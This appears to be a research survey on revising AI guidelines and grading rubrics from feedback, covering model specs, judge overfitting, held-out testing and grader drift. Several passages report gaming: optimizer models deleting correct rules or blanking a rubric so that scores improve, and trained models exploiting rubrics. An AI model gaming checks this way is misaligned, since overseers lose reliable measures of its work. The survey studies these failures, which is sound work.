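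| October 2026 | Reorganised the text around five values; added guidance on context and oversight; retired most detailed style guidance | None in the release note |

The October 2026 version of the Spec seems to be the latest. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which copies the company's announcements, listed no later update as of 24 November.

OpenAI mostly credits feedback in general terms. In one of the more specific cases, *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) says that OpenAI had heard requests to clarify the user's assumptions and give critical feedback, and had improved on both. It also says that early insights from the pilot studies "directly informed some modifications", but doesn't specify which. The September 2025 note credits the collective alignment study with several improvements to two sections, but doesn't list the improvements.

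Feedback may have played a part in an edit even if the release note doesn't mention it. The October 2025 guidance on delusions and emotional reliance followed public criticism of how chatbots had treated distressed users, which OpenAI's staff had surely heard. For a related update to GPT-5 earlier that month, the company credited mental health experts. Outsiders can count the edits, but they can't work out what share began as complaints, who made those complaints, or how many similar ones OpenAI turned down. If the public changelog listed the source of each edit, they could at least work out the share.

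The deletions are harder to interpret than the additions. Some have little effect on behaviour. The Spec once advised models to show their work on difficult calculations, and OpenAI says newer models learn to do this through reinforcement learning. The August 2026 update removed other guidance written for models that didn't reason before answering. A document can shrink this way without anyone changing their mind about what makes a good answer, which is another reason not to judge convergence by the size of the edits.

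The October 2026 deletions are more contentious. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI listed the five values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It removed most of the detailed style guidance so that style could adapt to what people prefer. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the previous one and found that "Love humanity" and "Be curious" no longer had their own sections. Mowshowitz objected that loving humanity was never a matter of style, but still found the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

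Under the new approach, one rule about warmth no longer has to cover both the user who wanted sympathy after a failed driving test and the user who only wanted the rebooking fee. The model has to work out what each user wants. OpenAI limits this inference. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users can ask for a particular perspective on a question, but the model shouldn't infer that preference merely from what it thinks they want to hear. Complaints about tone will probably now lead to changes in the models more often than in the Spec. On the day OpenAI retired the style guidance, it updated GPT-6 for some ChatGPT users to make replies more concise and less flattering.

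An edit can also change how binding a rule is without changing much of what it says. In September 2025 OpenAI added a principle that agents should control and communicate the side effects of their actions, for example by preferring reversible steps. In October 2026 it moved this principle from root level, which neither users nor developers can override, to user level, where an explicit user instruction can override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports the AI model Opus's opinion that it makes no functional difference, given what users could already do. Judging the same set of agent tasks under both versions would test this better.

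### Anthropic's change from principles to explanations

Anthropic took principles for Claude's first constitution, which it published in May 2023, from sources including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and DeepMind's rules for its Sparrow chatbot. It wrote others in response to its models' behaviour. Early models trained in this way could be judgmental or annoying, so staff added principles to encourage more proportionate responses, including one that favoured moral awareness without condescension. Anthropic presented it as an advantage of the method that developers can usually write a principle to discourage behaviour they dislike. In this simplest form of the revision loop, the complaints come from the developers themselves.

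At least one later addition came from the public. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it added a principle on respect for disability rights, taken from Collective Constitutional AI, its experiment in having members of the public draft a constitution. Outsiders can trace this edit from public input to a named principle, which is rarely possible with OpenAI's release notes.

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced the list with an explanatory document, introduced in *Claude's new constitution* (2026), that keeps firm rules only for some especially high-stakes cases. Anthropic had come to think that a model needs to understand the reasons for a behaviour to act well in situations no rule anticipated. The constitution gives the example of a rule that Claude must always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics. A model trained to follow this rule even when it doesn't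 help the person might learn the broader lesson that protecting itself matters more than the person's needs.

Anthropic called the constitution a work in progress, expected to find mistakes in it and promised to keep an up-to-date version on its website. It had asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for feedback, and it planned to consult specialists in law, philosophy, theology, psychology and other fields on later versions. Experts may well be good critics, but they aren't a sample of the people who use Claude. Asking Claude is odder still, because the earlier models' opinions of a new draft are partly a product of the principles it replaces, which Anthropic had used to train them.

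The form of the document affects how easily editors can turn a complaint into an edit. With a list, they can add a line and test it separately, much as Guo and Wolfe test OpenAI's clauses. With a long explanation, an editor who reads the complaint "cold" has to decide which consideration Claude weighed wrongly, and rewriting a paragraph about care may change replies unrelated to driving tests. But a model that is given the reason for a rule can tell when the rule has stopped serving its purpose, so the editors may need fewer exceptions later. Nobody has published a comparison of how the two forms hold up under repeated complaints.

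OpenAI has organised its Spec around five values, but Mowshowitz does not think this brings it closer to Anthropic's approach. He reads the values as still being principles and rules of action, whereas the Claude constitution emphasises character. If anything, he writes, the difference has grown.

### From single cases to a general rule

All of these procedures have a weak step, in which someone turns a verdict on one case into a rule for thousands of others. The complaint "cold" could have led to "Acknowledge the user's feelings first", "Don't open with a list" or "Ask whether the user wants advice". Any of the three might have satisfied the user who complained, but they give different results for the user who only asked about the rebooking fee.

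Many different rules can fit the same verdicts. Suppose that five yes-or-no features might matter, such as whether the user is upset and whether the user has asked a question. Together they define 2⁵, or 32, kinds of case. A rule assigns pass or fail to each kind, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible rules. If someone gives clear and consistent verdicts on 20 different kinds of case, as many as any participant in OpenAI's study reviewed, 12 kinds remain undecided and 2¹², or 4,096, rules still fit every verdict. Most are too absurd for any editor to consider, but several simple ones usually remain, and an editor can't tell from the verdicts which is right.

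Written explanations help a lot because they show which features people thought mattered, but they seldom show how broadly people would apply their reasons. A participant who wants the model to write a persuasive political message "because people should be free to make their case" may or may not want it to write 10,000 versions, each tailored to a different voter. OpenAI concedes that deciding whether explanations of single conversations support a general change "is not an exact science".

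Rankings are also hard to turn into edits because they only compare the available responses. If all four responses lecture the user, the one that participants rank highest may be the one that lectures least. An editor who treated it as a model of good behaviour would write a rule in favour of some lecturing, even though nobody wanted any.

Combining many people's verdicts can even produce a rule that none of them holds. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe judge three requests for jokes:

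| | About a politician | About a religion | About a politician's religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Ben | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
| Chloe | Refuse | Allow | Refuse |
| Majority | Allow | Allow | Refuse |

Suppose Ana has no objection to any joke, Ben dislikes jokes about religion, and Chloe dislikes jokes about politicians. An automated loop that looked for wording to match the majority would arrive at a rule that allows jokes about either subject but forbids jokes about both. The rule would match the majority's view of every joke, yet all three people would reject it. Theorists of collective choice call this the discursive dilemma. OpenAI concentrated on preferences shared across the crowd, which makes the problem less likely but doesn't rule it out. The company has since released CoVal, a dataset of crowd-written rubrics, and cautions that different prompts,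 populations and ways of combining the answers lead to different rubrics and scores.

Whoever applies the finished text has the opposite task of getting from a general rule to a verdict on a single case. OpenAI includes examples in the Spec to help with this, usually a pair of replies to a hard prompt, one compliant and one not. A good example is a close case, where a small change would reverse the verdict. Mowshowitz complains that in many of the new examples in the October 2026 version, several considerations each lead to the same answer. A judge can get such an example right without learning which consideration the rule was meant to express.

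Editors can narrow the choice of wording by looking for cases on which their drafts disagree. In the arithmetic above, each verdict on a new kind of case halves the number of rules that still fit, but editors learn almost nothing from a case on which all the plausible drafts agree. They learn much more from the question about the rebooking fee. If most people shown an answer with a sympathetic opening find the opening fawning, the editors know before publishing that "Acknowledge the user's feelings first" is too broad.

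## When repeated edits settle, and when they overfit

After editors publish a new wording, more complaints arrive and the editors revise it again. Whether the revisions ever stop depends largely on how the editors decide which ones to keep. The easiest case to analyse is one where only the guideline's wording changes, while the chatbot's replies, the experts' verdicts on them, and the judge model that applies the guideline stay fixed.

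### Why the edits eventually stop

Suppose experts have judged whether 200 replies are warm enough, and an LLM judge applying the current guideline agrees with them on 160, or 80%. The developer accepts an edit only if it raises this number. Each accepted edit gains at least one case and the number can't exceed 200, so the developer can accept at most 40 edits. If an edit has to gain four cases, the limit is 10. The text therefore stops changing eventually, however long editors keep proposing edits. This holds even if the judge's verdicts vary from run to run, as long as each new edit has to beat the highest score on record. But a noisy judge makes it more likely that the text settles on a version that scored well by luck.

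For the edits to settle, though, the rule for keeping them has to require an improvement. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes automated loops that rewrite prompts, mostly for reviewing contracts, and keep an edit if the pass rate on the training cases doesn't fall. Under that rule, a prompt could keep changing indefinitely among versions with the same score.

The edits stop when no proposed edit gains more cases than it loses, which isn't evidence that the guideline is right. Nobody may have proposed the edit it needs, or the developer may have rejected half of that edit without seeing the other half. Say one editor suggests "Open with sympathy". The developer rejects it because it gains five cases where the user was upset but loses eight where the user had a practical question. A second editor suggests "Skip the sympathy if the question is practical". The developer rejects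 this too, because the guideline doesn't ask for sympathy yet, so the edit changes nothing. Together, the two sentences would have gained the five cases without losing the eight.

The reference judgments can also be wrong. In one of Wahi's loops, a corrupted label led the optimizer, the model that proposes edits, to delete correct compliance rules to make the verdicts match. In an early prototype, an optimizer replaced a judge's rubric for code quality with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose without ratings, so the software filled in a 3 out of 5 for every quality. These 3s happened to be closer to the human average than the judge's earlier 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points and the loop accepted the edit.

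Even so, testing edits on cases seems much safer than choosing the version that reads better. In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) had a model add a plausible but harmful criterion to standard rubrics, then asked two other models which version was better. From the text alone, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose correctly 72% of the time on one benchmark, but only 40% and 38% on two others, worse than guessing. When it compared responses written to satisfy each version, it was right 84%, 91% and 73% of the time on the same benchmarks.

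### How worthless edits can look like improvements

An edit can raise the score by luck even if every reference judgment is correct. With 200 cases and 80% agreement, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 percentage points. Suppose the editors test 20 edits that make no real difference. If the 20 scores vary independently, the best will on average be about 5 points (1.9 standard errors) above 80%. On 200 new cases, that edit would probably fall back to around 80%.

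Independence is a strong assumption because small edits to the same guideline leave most verdicts unchanged, so their scores tend to move together. If each edit changes only 10 verdicts at random, and each change is as likely to be right as wrong, the best of the 20 edits will look about 3 points better. That is still enough for the developer to accept it, and the editors can then test 20 variations of that edit and get another chance improvement.

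This kind of overfitting doesn't require anyone to cheat or even to look at the individual cases, because choosing the highest score is enough.

Luck probably doesn't explain all the gains researchers report. *SPLICE* (2026) describes a method that repeatedly critiques a prompt, revises it and keeps the best versions. One test used the method to bring a judge model's ratings of chatbot responses closer to those of human annotators. Averaged over six judge models, it did better than picking the best of up to 15 rewrites made without this process. If the gains came only from picking versions that scored well by chance, the best of 15 should have done nearly as well, unless the method tried many more versions.

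But the improved rubric may suit those annotators in particular. It contained a "default high" instruction, which presumably helped because the annotators were more generous than the judge. With stricter annotators, the same instruction would make agreement worse.

### Held-out cases and the Ladder

To guard against overfitting, *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends three stages, Explore, Select and Evaluate. Editors can draft changes using one set of cases, choose between the drafts using a second, and test the chosen draft on a third set not used in either earlier stage.

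When a model edits the criteria, its instructions can enforce the separation between calibration and validation cases. In *SkillCoach* (2026), the model that edits the rubric sees only the calibration cases and must not request evidence from the validation cases. It proposes one small patch at a time, can't change the weights, and is told to return an empty list if it has no useful edit.

Wahi's system warns whenever an edit improves the pass rate on the training cases but not on the held-out ones. The check is sensible, but it will raise false alarms on small sets. Wahi's test suites had between 9 and 100 cases. In the smallest, a single verdict could move the pass rate by 11 points, and by more once the cases were split into training and held-out sets.

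Not every loop overfits noticeably. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) reports on an automated loop that refined prompts for extracting facts from hospital discharge notes. Agreement between prompts on the 150 notes used for refinement was close to that on 150 held-out notes, which the researchers used only once, after the loop had finished. However, prompts can agree on a wrong answer.

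A held-out set also becomes less reliable with use. If editors revise a failed edit and test it on the same set again, they have started to select edits by their held-out scores. Machine learning competitions on Kaggle have the same problem. Teams repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard, which can lead them to overfit to the cases used to compute those scores.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, propose a leaderboard that reveals less by showing a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeating the old one. With a margin of 2 points and a previous best of 80%, the leaderboard still shows 80% for a submission that scores 81%, but shows 84% for one that scores 84%. The team can't learn from small fluctuations, and it can see at most about 50 improvements, however many submissions it makes.

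To show what the Ladder prevents, Blum and Hardt attacked an ordinary leaderboard with random guesses. Their simulated contest had 12,000 yes-or-no questions, 4,000 of which determined the public score. The attacker submitted random answers, kept the submissions that scored above 50%, and combined them by majority vote. The combined answers scored well above chance on the 4,000 public questions but no better than chance on the other 8,000. The possible error of an ordinary leaderboard grows with the square root of the number of submissions. Under the Ladder, the upper limit on the error grows only with the cube root of the logarithm of that number, and the bias stayed small in the simulation.

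For a guideline, the equivalent is to tell editors only whether an edit beat the current text by the margin, without showing them the held-out cases it got wrong. This is useful with 200 cases but doesn't guarantee much, because Blum and Hardt's bound is too loose for so small a set. They also offer a version that automatically sets the margin at one standard error of the difference between the two texts' scores. In the example where each worthless edit changes 10 verdicts, that margin is about 1.6 points, and at least one of 20 such edits would almost certainly exceed it. So a developer that tests many edits needs a larger margin or more cases.

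If one participant has several accounts, the required number of cases also increases, in proportion to the number of accounts (*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, 2015). A company could have the same problem if five teams tested their edits separately on the same held-out cases and then shared their results.

Repeated testing can be harmless in practice. Blum and Hardt recalculated the results of a Kaggle contest with 1,785 valid submissions and found that the Ladder would hardly have changed the rankings, because the ordinary leaderboard had overfitted very little. They suggest that people who use held-out cases only to check whether a new version is clearly better are already, in effect, following the Ladder.

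### What happened when researchers refined rubrics

*Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise* (Harada, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) applied the accept-if-better rule to essay grading. In each of 10 rounds, a model scored 10 essays and explained its scores. It then received the human scores and rewrote the rubric. The new version replaced the old one only if it raised the model's agreement with human scores on 100 validation essays.

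The researchers started from three rubrics: the official one, a simplified version, and a single line asking the model to "rate the response on a scale of 1 to 6" (1 to 5 for one dataset). They measured agreement on separate test essays, 179 from the ASAP dataset and 1,100 from TOEFL11, using quadratic weighted kappa, a version of kappa that weights large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

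| Starting rubric | ASAP, unrefined | ASAP, refined | TOEFL11, unrefined | TOEFL11, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Simplified | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| One line | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The refined one-line rubric did better than the official text on both datasets. But refinement slightly lowered the test scores of the other two TOEFL11 rubrics, even though the rule accepts only edits that improve agreement on the validation essays. The validation gains seem not to have carried over to the test essays, although the drops are small enough to be noise. Refined rubrics did better than the official ones for four of the five models on ASAP and two of the five on TOEFL11.

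A rubric that accurately predicts human scores may still be a poor description of good writing. The refined rubrics contained rules that assign a particular score whenever the model detects a particular feature. These rules may work well on essays by students who have never seen them, but much less well once students write to satisfy them.

Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, came closer to a complaint-driven loop. They started from comments that reviewers attach to particular passages of a document. A model drafts a rubric from these comments, then uses it to predict what the reviewer said about each passage and lists the criteria it relied on. A judge model scores each prediction from 0 to 10 against the real comment. Another model then updates the rubric:

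- If the rubric missed a concern, it adds a criterion.
- If a criterion is too broad, it splits or rewrites it.
- If a criterion was applied in the wrong place, it clarifies when the criterion applies.
- If criteria overlap, it merges or removes them.

In the research proposal task, the rubric grew from five criteria to nine, including one for literature reviews that list papers without comparing them. After 10 rounds, the researchers chose the version with the best validation score and tested it on documents they had not used in the process. Across nine tasks, the average score was 2.90 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first draft and 4.93 with the refined version, so the first draft accounted for 87% of the gain. Scores on the training and validation documents rose together, with no clear sign of overfitting.

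The refined rubrics covered more of what experts had asked for, but they also contained more unnecessary or inappropriate criteria in four of the six domains that had an expert rubric for comparison. Yang and colleagues illustrate the possible harm with a rubric that has one criterion for naming Australia's capital correctly and two for style, so a stylish wrong answer outscores a plain "Canberra".

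Only two of the nine tasks used comments that reviewers had written during their normal work. For the other seven, a model wrote the comments from existing rubrics, which probably made the criteria easier to recover. On the two tasks with real comments, refinement raised the score by about 0.2 points, from 3.21 to 3.42 and from 8.54 to 8.71. Reviewers' comments are also much more informative than typical complaints because they identify a passage and usually explain what is wrong with it.

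*CoReflect* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tracked a rubric's stability over three rounds. Simulated users talked to seven chatbots, a judge model scored the conversations, and another model looked for recurring patterns and revised both the rubric and the plans for the next conversations. Agreement between the judge and three human annotators rose from a weighted kappa of 0.44 to 0.56 and then 0.59. The correlation between chatbot rankings from different subsets of the conversations also rose, from 0.68 to 0.92.

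The chatbots' scores hadn't settled, although the shrinking gains in agreement look like convergence. The spread between their average scores grew from 0.062 to 0.128 and then to 0.194, the same increase each time. The rankings became more consistent, but that consistency was measured within each round, so it doesn't show that the rankings stayed the same from one round to the next.

The human annotators also switched to the revised rubric each round, so they and the judge may have come to agree because both were following the same, more detailed instructions. Han and Kim avoided this problem by comparing judges with existing human ratings, and found no detectable gain in agreement. Agreement was slightly lower after they rewrote the most disputed clauses than after they rewrote randomly chosen ones, though the differences could be due to chance.

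*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) refines rubrics without human labels. Its pipeline adds criteria for requirements or flaws the rubric has missed, then prunes any criteria that seem misleading, including those that a weaker model's answers meet clearly more often than a stronger model's. The researchers tested the results by ranking answers from eight models they hadn't used to build the rubrics, and comparing the rankings with those from expert-written rubrics. The first round of refinement improved the average correlation by 11.9% and the second by a further 5.1%, to 0.428. That correlation is modest, and two rounds are too few to tell whether the rubric was settling.

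Their pruning rule assumes that the stronger model is better in every respect that matters. If an older chatbot was warmer than its more capable successor, a criterion for warmth would favor the older one, and the pipeline would remove that criterion as a mistake, possibly while users were complaining that the new model was cold.

Of these four studies, only *CoReflect* lacked a held-out test. None used complaints from people using an AI system. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) does draw on real conversations with AI agents. Its rubric has 24 features, some of which record users' reactions, such as corrections, frustration and requests to undo the work. But experts settled the list during development and didn't revise it in response to later complaints.

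### When the guideline changes the replies

So far the replies have stayed the same while the guideline changed. In a real product, the developer trains the chatbot on the guideline, so an edit changes the replies and therefore the next complaints. Chen and colleagues describe a similar feedback loop across AI development, in which more capable models require new rubrics, which help train the next models.

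Training a model on a rubric can also expose faults that earlier replies didn't reveal. In *Chasing the Tail* (2025), models trained on initial rubrics for health and finance peaked early and then got rapidly worse, presumably because they had learned to earn points in ways the rubrics' authors hadn't intended. Repeatedly refining the rubrics with varied, excellent answers delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. A developer therefore needs experts to judge new replies after each round of training, because held-out replies from the old model can't show what the new one has learned to exploit.

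Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied this kind of feedback mathematically. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank then collects new data and updates its model, which changes the data again. Perdomo and colleagues asked when this process settles at a stable point, where the model is already the best one for the data it produces.

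Suppose a developer sets its chatbot's warmth on a scale from 0 to 10. Each month it asks users how warm they would like the bot to be and adopts the average answer. Users react against what they have just experienced, so their average answer is 9 minus half the current warmth. If the bot starts at 2, users ask for 8. At 8 they ask for 5, then for 6.5, then 5.75, and the setting approaches 6. If they react twice as strongly and ask for 12 minus the current warmth, the setting alternates between 2 and 10 forever.

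The general result is that repeated updating converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ / β

The three quantities are:

- **Sensitivity (ε)** limits how far the data can move when the rule changes by one unit. In the first version of the warmth example it is 0.5, since one extra point of warmth changes the average request by half a point.
- **Strong convexity (γ)** measures how sharply the loss, or the cost of errors, curves upwards around the best rule. If γ is large, the data pin down the best rule firmly and a small shift in the data doesn't move it far.
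- **Joint smoothness (β)** limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the rule or the data change. If β is large, a small shift in the data can tilt the loss a lot and so move the best rule further.

Each update multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, where ε is the sensitivity. If the loss is the squared difference between the bot's warmth and the warmth a user wants, β and γ are equal, so the sensitivity has to be below 1 to guarantee that the distance shrinks. A sensitivity of 0.5 halves the distance each month, while a sensitivity of 1 can keep the setting swinging back and forth.

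Perdomo and colleagues also proved that updating can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. In one of their examples, the data are 1 whenever the rule is below one half and 0 otherwise, so the updates alternate between 1 and 0 and never reach the best choice, one half. Complaints can work in much the same way, because "cold" shows which way to move but not how far. If users complain only that the bot is "cold" below 6 and only that it is "fawning" above 6, editors who take the complaints at face value may swing between extremes.

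Smaller edits often reduce such swings. In the second version of the warmth example, a developer that moved only halfway towards the users' request would go straight from 2 to 6. But *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) shows that small steps can also fail once ε reaches γ/β. If users get used to warmth and their request rises by 1.2 points for each point they receive, even tiny steps can raise the bot's warmth to the top of the scale.

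The data may also change for reasons unrelated to the rule, such as when a product launches in a new country. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) finds that this loosens the condition for convergence, because the rule influences less of the data. But the stable point then moves, so the developer has to keep editing to stay close to it.

### A stable guideline can be the worst one

A stable rule is the best one for the data it produces, but another rule might produce better data. Suppose a tutoring chatbot's guideline sets the amount of detail in its answers, from 0 to 1. Fuller answers interest students more, so their interest is always three-quarters of the current level of detail. The benefit to students is their interest times the detail, minus the effort of reading, which is half the square of the detail.

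At full detail, interest is 0.75 and the benefit is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. The editors calculate that for students with an interest of 0.75, reducing the detail level to 0.75 would raise the benefit to 0.28. They make the cut, but interest falls to 0.56 and the benefit to 0.14. They cut again for the same reason, and the benefit falls to 0.08. The guideline converges to no detail and no benefit, even though full detail was the best setting available. Each edit was an improvement according to the data the editors had at the time.

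*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that repeated updating can lead to the worst possible rule in this way even when the convergence condition holds. In its example, this happens when the sensitivity is between 0.5γ/β and γ/β. The tutoring example falls in that range, with γ/β equal to 1 and a sensitivity of 0.75.

The stable rule is close to the best rule if the rule barely changes the data. Perdomo and colleagues show that the two are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L limits how much the loss can change as the data shift. To find the best rule when users respond strongly, the developer has to learn how they would behave under guidelines it isn't using. It could try several versions on random groups of users for a few months, then compare how well each group is doing.

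These theorems apply to guidelines only by analogy. They are about rules made of numbers, and there's no natural unit for the distance between "be warm" and "be friendly". Strong convexity implies a single best rule for any set of data, whereas two quite different wordings may work equally well, with nothing meaningful halfway between them. Editors also fix the problems they have noticed rather than finding the best possible text for each month's complaints, and if the complaints conflict, they have to decide whose to follow. So nobody can calculate ε, γ or β for a guideline and prove that it will settle.

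A developer can still look for the same pattern by measuring what share of verdicts each edit changes on a fixed batch of cases. Successive changes of 12%, 6% and 3% are consistent with each edit halving the remaining distance to a stable version, while 12%, 11% and 13% show no sign of settling. To estimate how strongly users respond, the developer could release an edit to a random 5% of users and compare their complaints with everyone else's before releasing it to all of them.

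Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same rule produces the same data no matter when someone deploys it. That is doubtful for chatbots, because users remember earlier versions. Someone who has seen the bot go from curt to gushing may object to a moderate tone they would have accepted a year earlier. The experts who supply the reference judgments may also change their minds about what counts as warm.

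## How graders' standards move as they see more outputs

People who grade chatbot replies often work out what they want while they grade, so an expert who passes a reply on Monday may fail it on Friday. Editors usually treat experts' verdicts as a fixed target for the guideline, so a guideline that matches the first verdict will then look wrong, even though nobody has edited it or complained.

### The study that named criteria drift

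In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues coined the term "criteria drift". They built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's outputs, and watched nine practitioners use it. All nine had already built software that used language models.

In the main task, GPT-3.5-Turbo had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and describe each one in a sentence, without extracting hashtags. The practitioners had up to 40 minutes to assemble checks that would catch bad answers. GPT-4 suggested criteria, which the practitioners could edit, delete or add to. It then wrote several versions of each check, some in Python and some as instructions for an LLM judge. Meanwhile, the practitioners graded answers thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and EvalGen kept the version of each check that best matched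 their grades.

Two participants graded 5 to 10 answers before choosing any criteria. The other seven started from criteria, mostly GPT-4's suggestions, and at least one of them later regretted not looking at answers first. Five of the nine changed their criteria as they graded. They wanted new criteria when they saw unexpected kinds of bad answers, and they reinterpreted existing ones. Two participants first failed any answer that listed something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more answers, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. A sixth participant noticed that some answers contained "#Nike" and others just "Nike", and began to wonder what the rule against hashtags should cover, saying, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

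Several people realised they needed to change earlier grades. One person instead twice failed an answer that didn't seem bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. That person's standard would have looked stable to anyone who saw only the grades.

Shankar and colleagues describe a catch-22 in which people need criteria to grade outputs but need to grade outputs to discover their criteria. They doubt that longer sessions would solve this, because graders had adapted their criteria to the outputs and new outputs would keep arriving.

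That prediction goes beyond the study's evidence, which shows that criteria drift happens but not how often or how far standards move. The nine participants volunteered through a Twitter post, and only three went back for a second round of revisions. The researchers didn't count changed grades or compare the participants with people who graded under fixed criteria. Most participants also worked with someone else's prompt, so some of the requirements they discovered may have been ones they would have known from the start in their own products.

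Many of the participants' changes to their criteria were also deliberate, and they could say why they made them. Such changes become drift in the wider sense, a shift that no one decided on, when graders on a team make them separately and nobody writes them down.

### Better criteria, or criteria that fit the examples?

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, separated the criteria people write before seeing outputs from those they write afterwards. They recruited five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten lay users who had received help with nutrition or maths. Each participant read three prompts, such as a request for weight-loss advice, and wrote criteria for a good answer. The participants then read three chatbots' answers to each prompt and revised their criteria.

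Before reading the answers, the dietitians wrote no criteria about how understandable an answer should be. Afterwards they wrote an average of 4.2 each. The number of criteria requiring the chatbot to ask the user follow-up questions fell from 2.6 to 0.6. The criteria written by experts, lay users and the five LLMs that did the same exercise also became more alike, because all of them started to write criteria about features present in the answers, such as bulleted lists.

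Szymanski and colleagues ask whether this change in graders' criteria is genuine drift or closer to overfitting. Their study can't distinguish the two because everyone in a field saw the same answers. Showing half the dietitians one set of answers and the other half a different set would help. Criteria that both halves added would probably reflect what dietitians care about, while criteria that only one half added would probably reflect the answers that half saw.

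Some of the changes look like neither. One dietitian added a ban on paleo diets and carb cycling after an answer recommended them. The dietitian surely already objected to them and hadn't thought to write it down. The LLMs rarely responded to errors this way, and mostly turned what was already in the answers into requirements. A developer who asks a model to update a rubric from recent outputs may therefore turn the outputs' faults into rules.

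*EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) followed 15 IBM employees through 131 evaluations. The participants wrote a criterion, compared an LLM judge's verdicts with their own and revised the criterion until they were satisfied. When they graded outputs one at a time, 37% of their refinements made the definition more specific. One participant first required a company's party email to be inclusive and mention several cultures' holidays, then added that it should use words such as "holiday" and "festive". Another decided that inclusiveness also applied to money and added a $40 limit on gifts.

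A further 18% of the refinements changed the judge model instead of the criterion. Participants sometimes changed their own verdicts too, and one decided the judge had applied the criterion more accurately than they had. Changing the criterion, the judge model or the verdict can raise agreement between person and judge, but only the first is visible in the criterion's text. Ashktorab and colleagues recommend showing people more varied tasks so that they don't write overly specific criteria.

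These studies support the basic EvalGen finding in other settings, but they are small, and none of them had graders respond to users' complaints. They also don't show how much of the movement is noise. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate research ideas in two rounds, usually a few weeks apart. They repeated one idea in both rounds without telling the participants. Its average score rose by 0.44 points out of 10, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no general shift. Individual scores moved so much that a change of less than about 4.4 points could have been noise.

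Even so, ignoring the repeated idea would have misled Zhang and colleagues. Between the rounds, they tuned an LLM evaluator to the first ratings and used it to choose new ideas for the second round. The apparent improvement in the ideas disappeared once they adjusted for the change in how participants rated the repeated one. A developer that edits a guideline and then collects fresh ratings could likewise credit the edit for an increase that came from graders rating more generously.

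### When clear violations become rare

A grader's standard may also depend on how often bad outputs turn up. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some participants, the experimenters gradually reduced the share of blue dots from half to 6%. These participants began to call some dots blue that they had earlier called purple.

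The same thing happened with less abstract judgments. When threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, they began to object to innocuous ones. With the dots, the effect persisted even when the experimenters warned people about it or paid them to resist it. So telling graders to be consistent probably isn't enough to keep their standards from shifting.

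This could widen a rule. Suppose a chatbot's replies are spread evenly from 0 to 100 on a scale of coldness, and graders always fail the coldest fifth of what they have recently seen. In the first month they fail replies above 80. The developer trains the chatbot to stop producing those, so in the second month replies range from 0 to 80 and the coldest fifth starts at 64. In the third month it starts at 51. The failure rate stays at 20% although the chatbot is getting warmer, and a reply at 70 passes in the first month but fails in the second. If an editor then adds that reply to the guideline as an example of coldness, the written rule covers replies that graders used to pass.

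Real graders presumably remember something of the old standard, so they would move less than this, and they may even move the other way. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis, covers experiments on visual search, where people tend to miss a larger share of targets, such as weapons in X-rayed bags, when the targets are rare. The bigger the difference in how common the targets were, the more people's threshold for reporting one shifted, and feedback made the shift larger. A moderator who scans long conversations for one abusive sentence is doing a similar search. Judging whether a short reply is cold is closer to the dots, because the whole reply is visible and only the boundary of the category is vague.

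There seems to be no published test of whether LLM judges widen a criterion in this way. Albrecht and Spektor (2025) argue in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* that AI models should show the effect if researchers want to treat them as theories of cognition, but they also cite evidence that the effect in people depends on social context. An LLM judge that grades each reply in a separate request has no recent replies to compare it with. The effect could still occur if the developer has the judge grade several replies in one request, or keeps updating the judge's examples with verdicts from human graders whose standards have shifted.

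LLM judges may instead be too rigid. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), most safety judges kept their verdicts on a large majority of samples after receiving new information about the context. They changed them more often for samples with unusual wording. The added information wasn't about how common violations were, so this is only indirect evidence.

### The same text under a new judge

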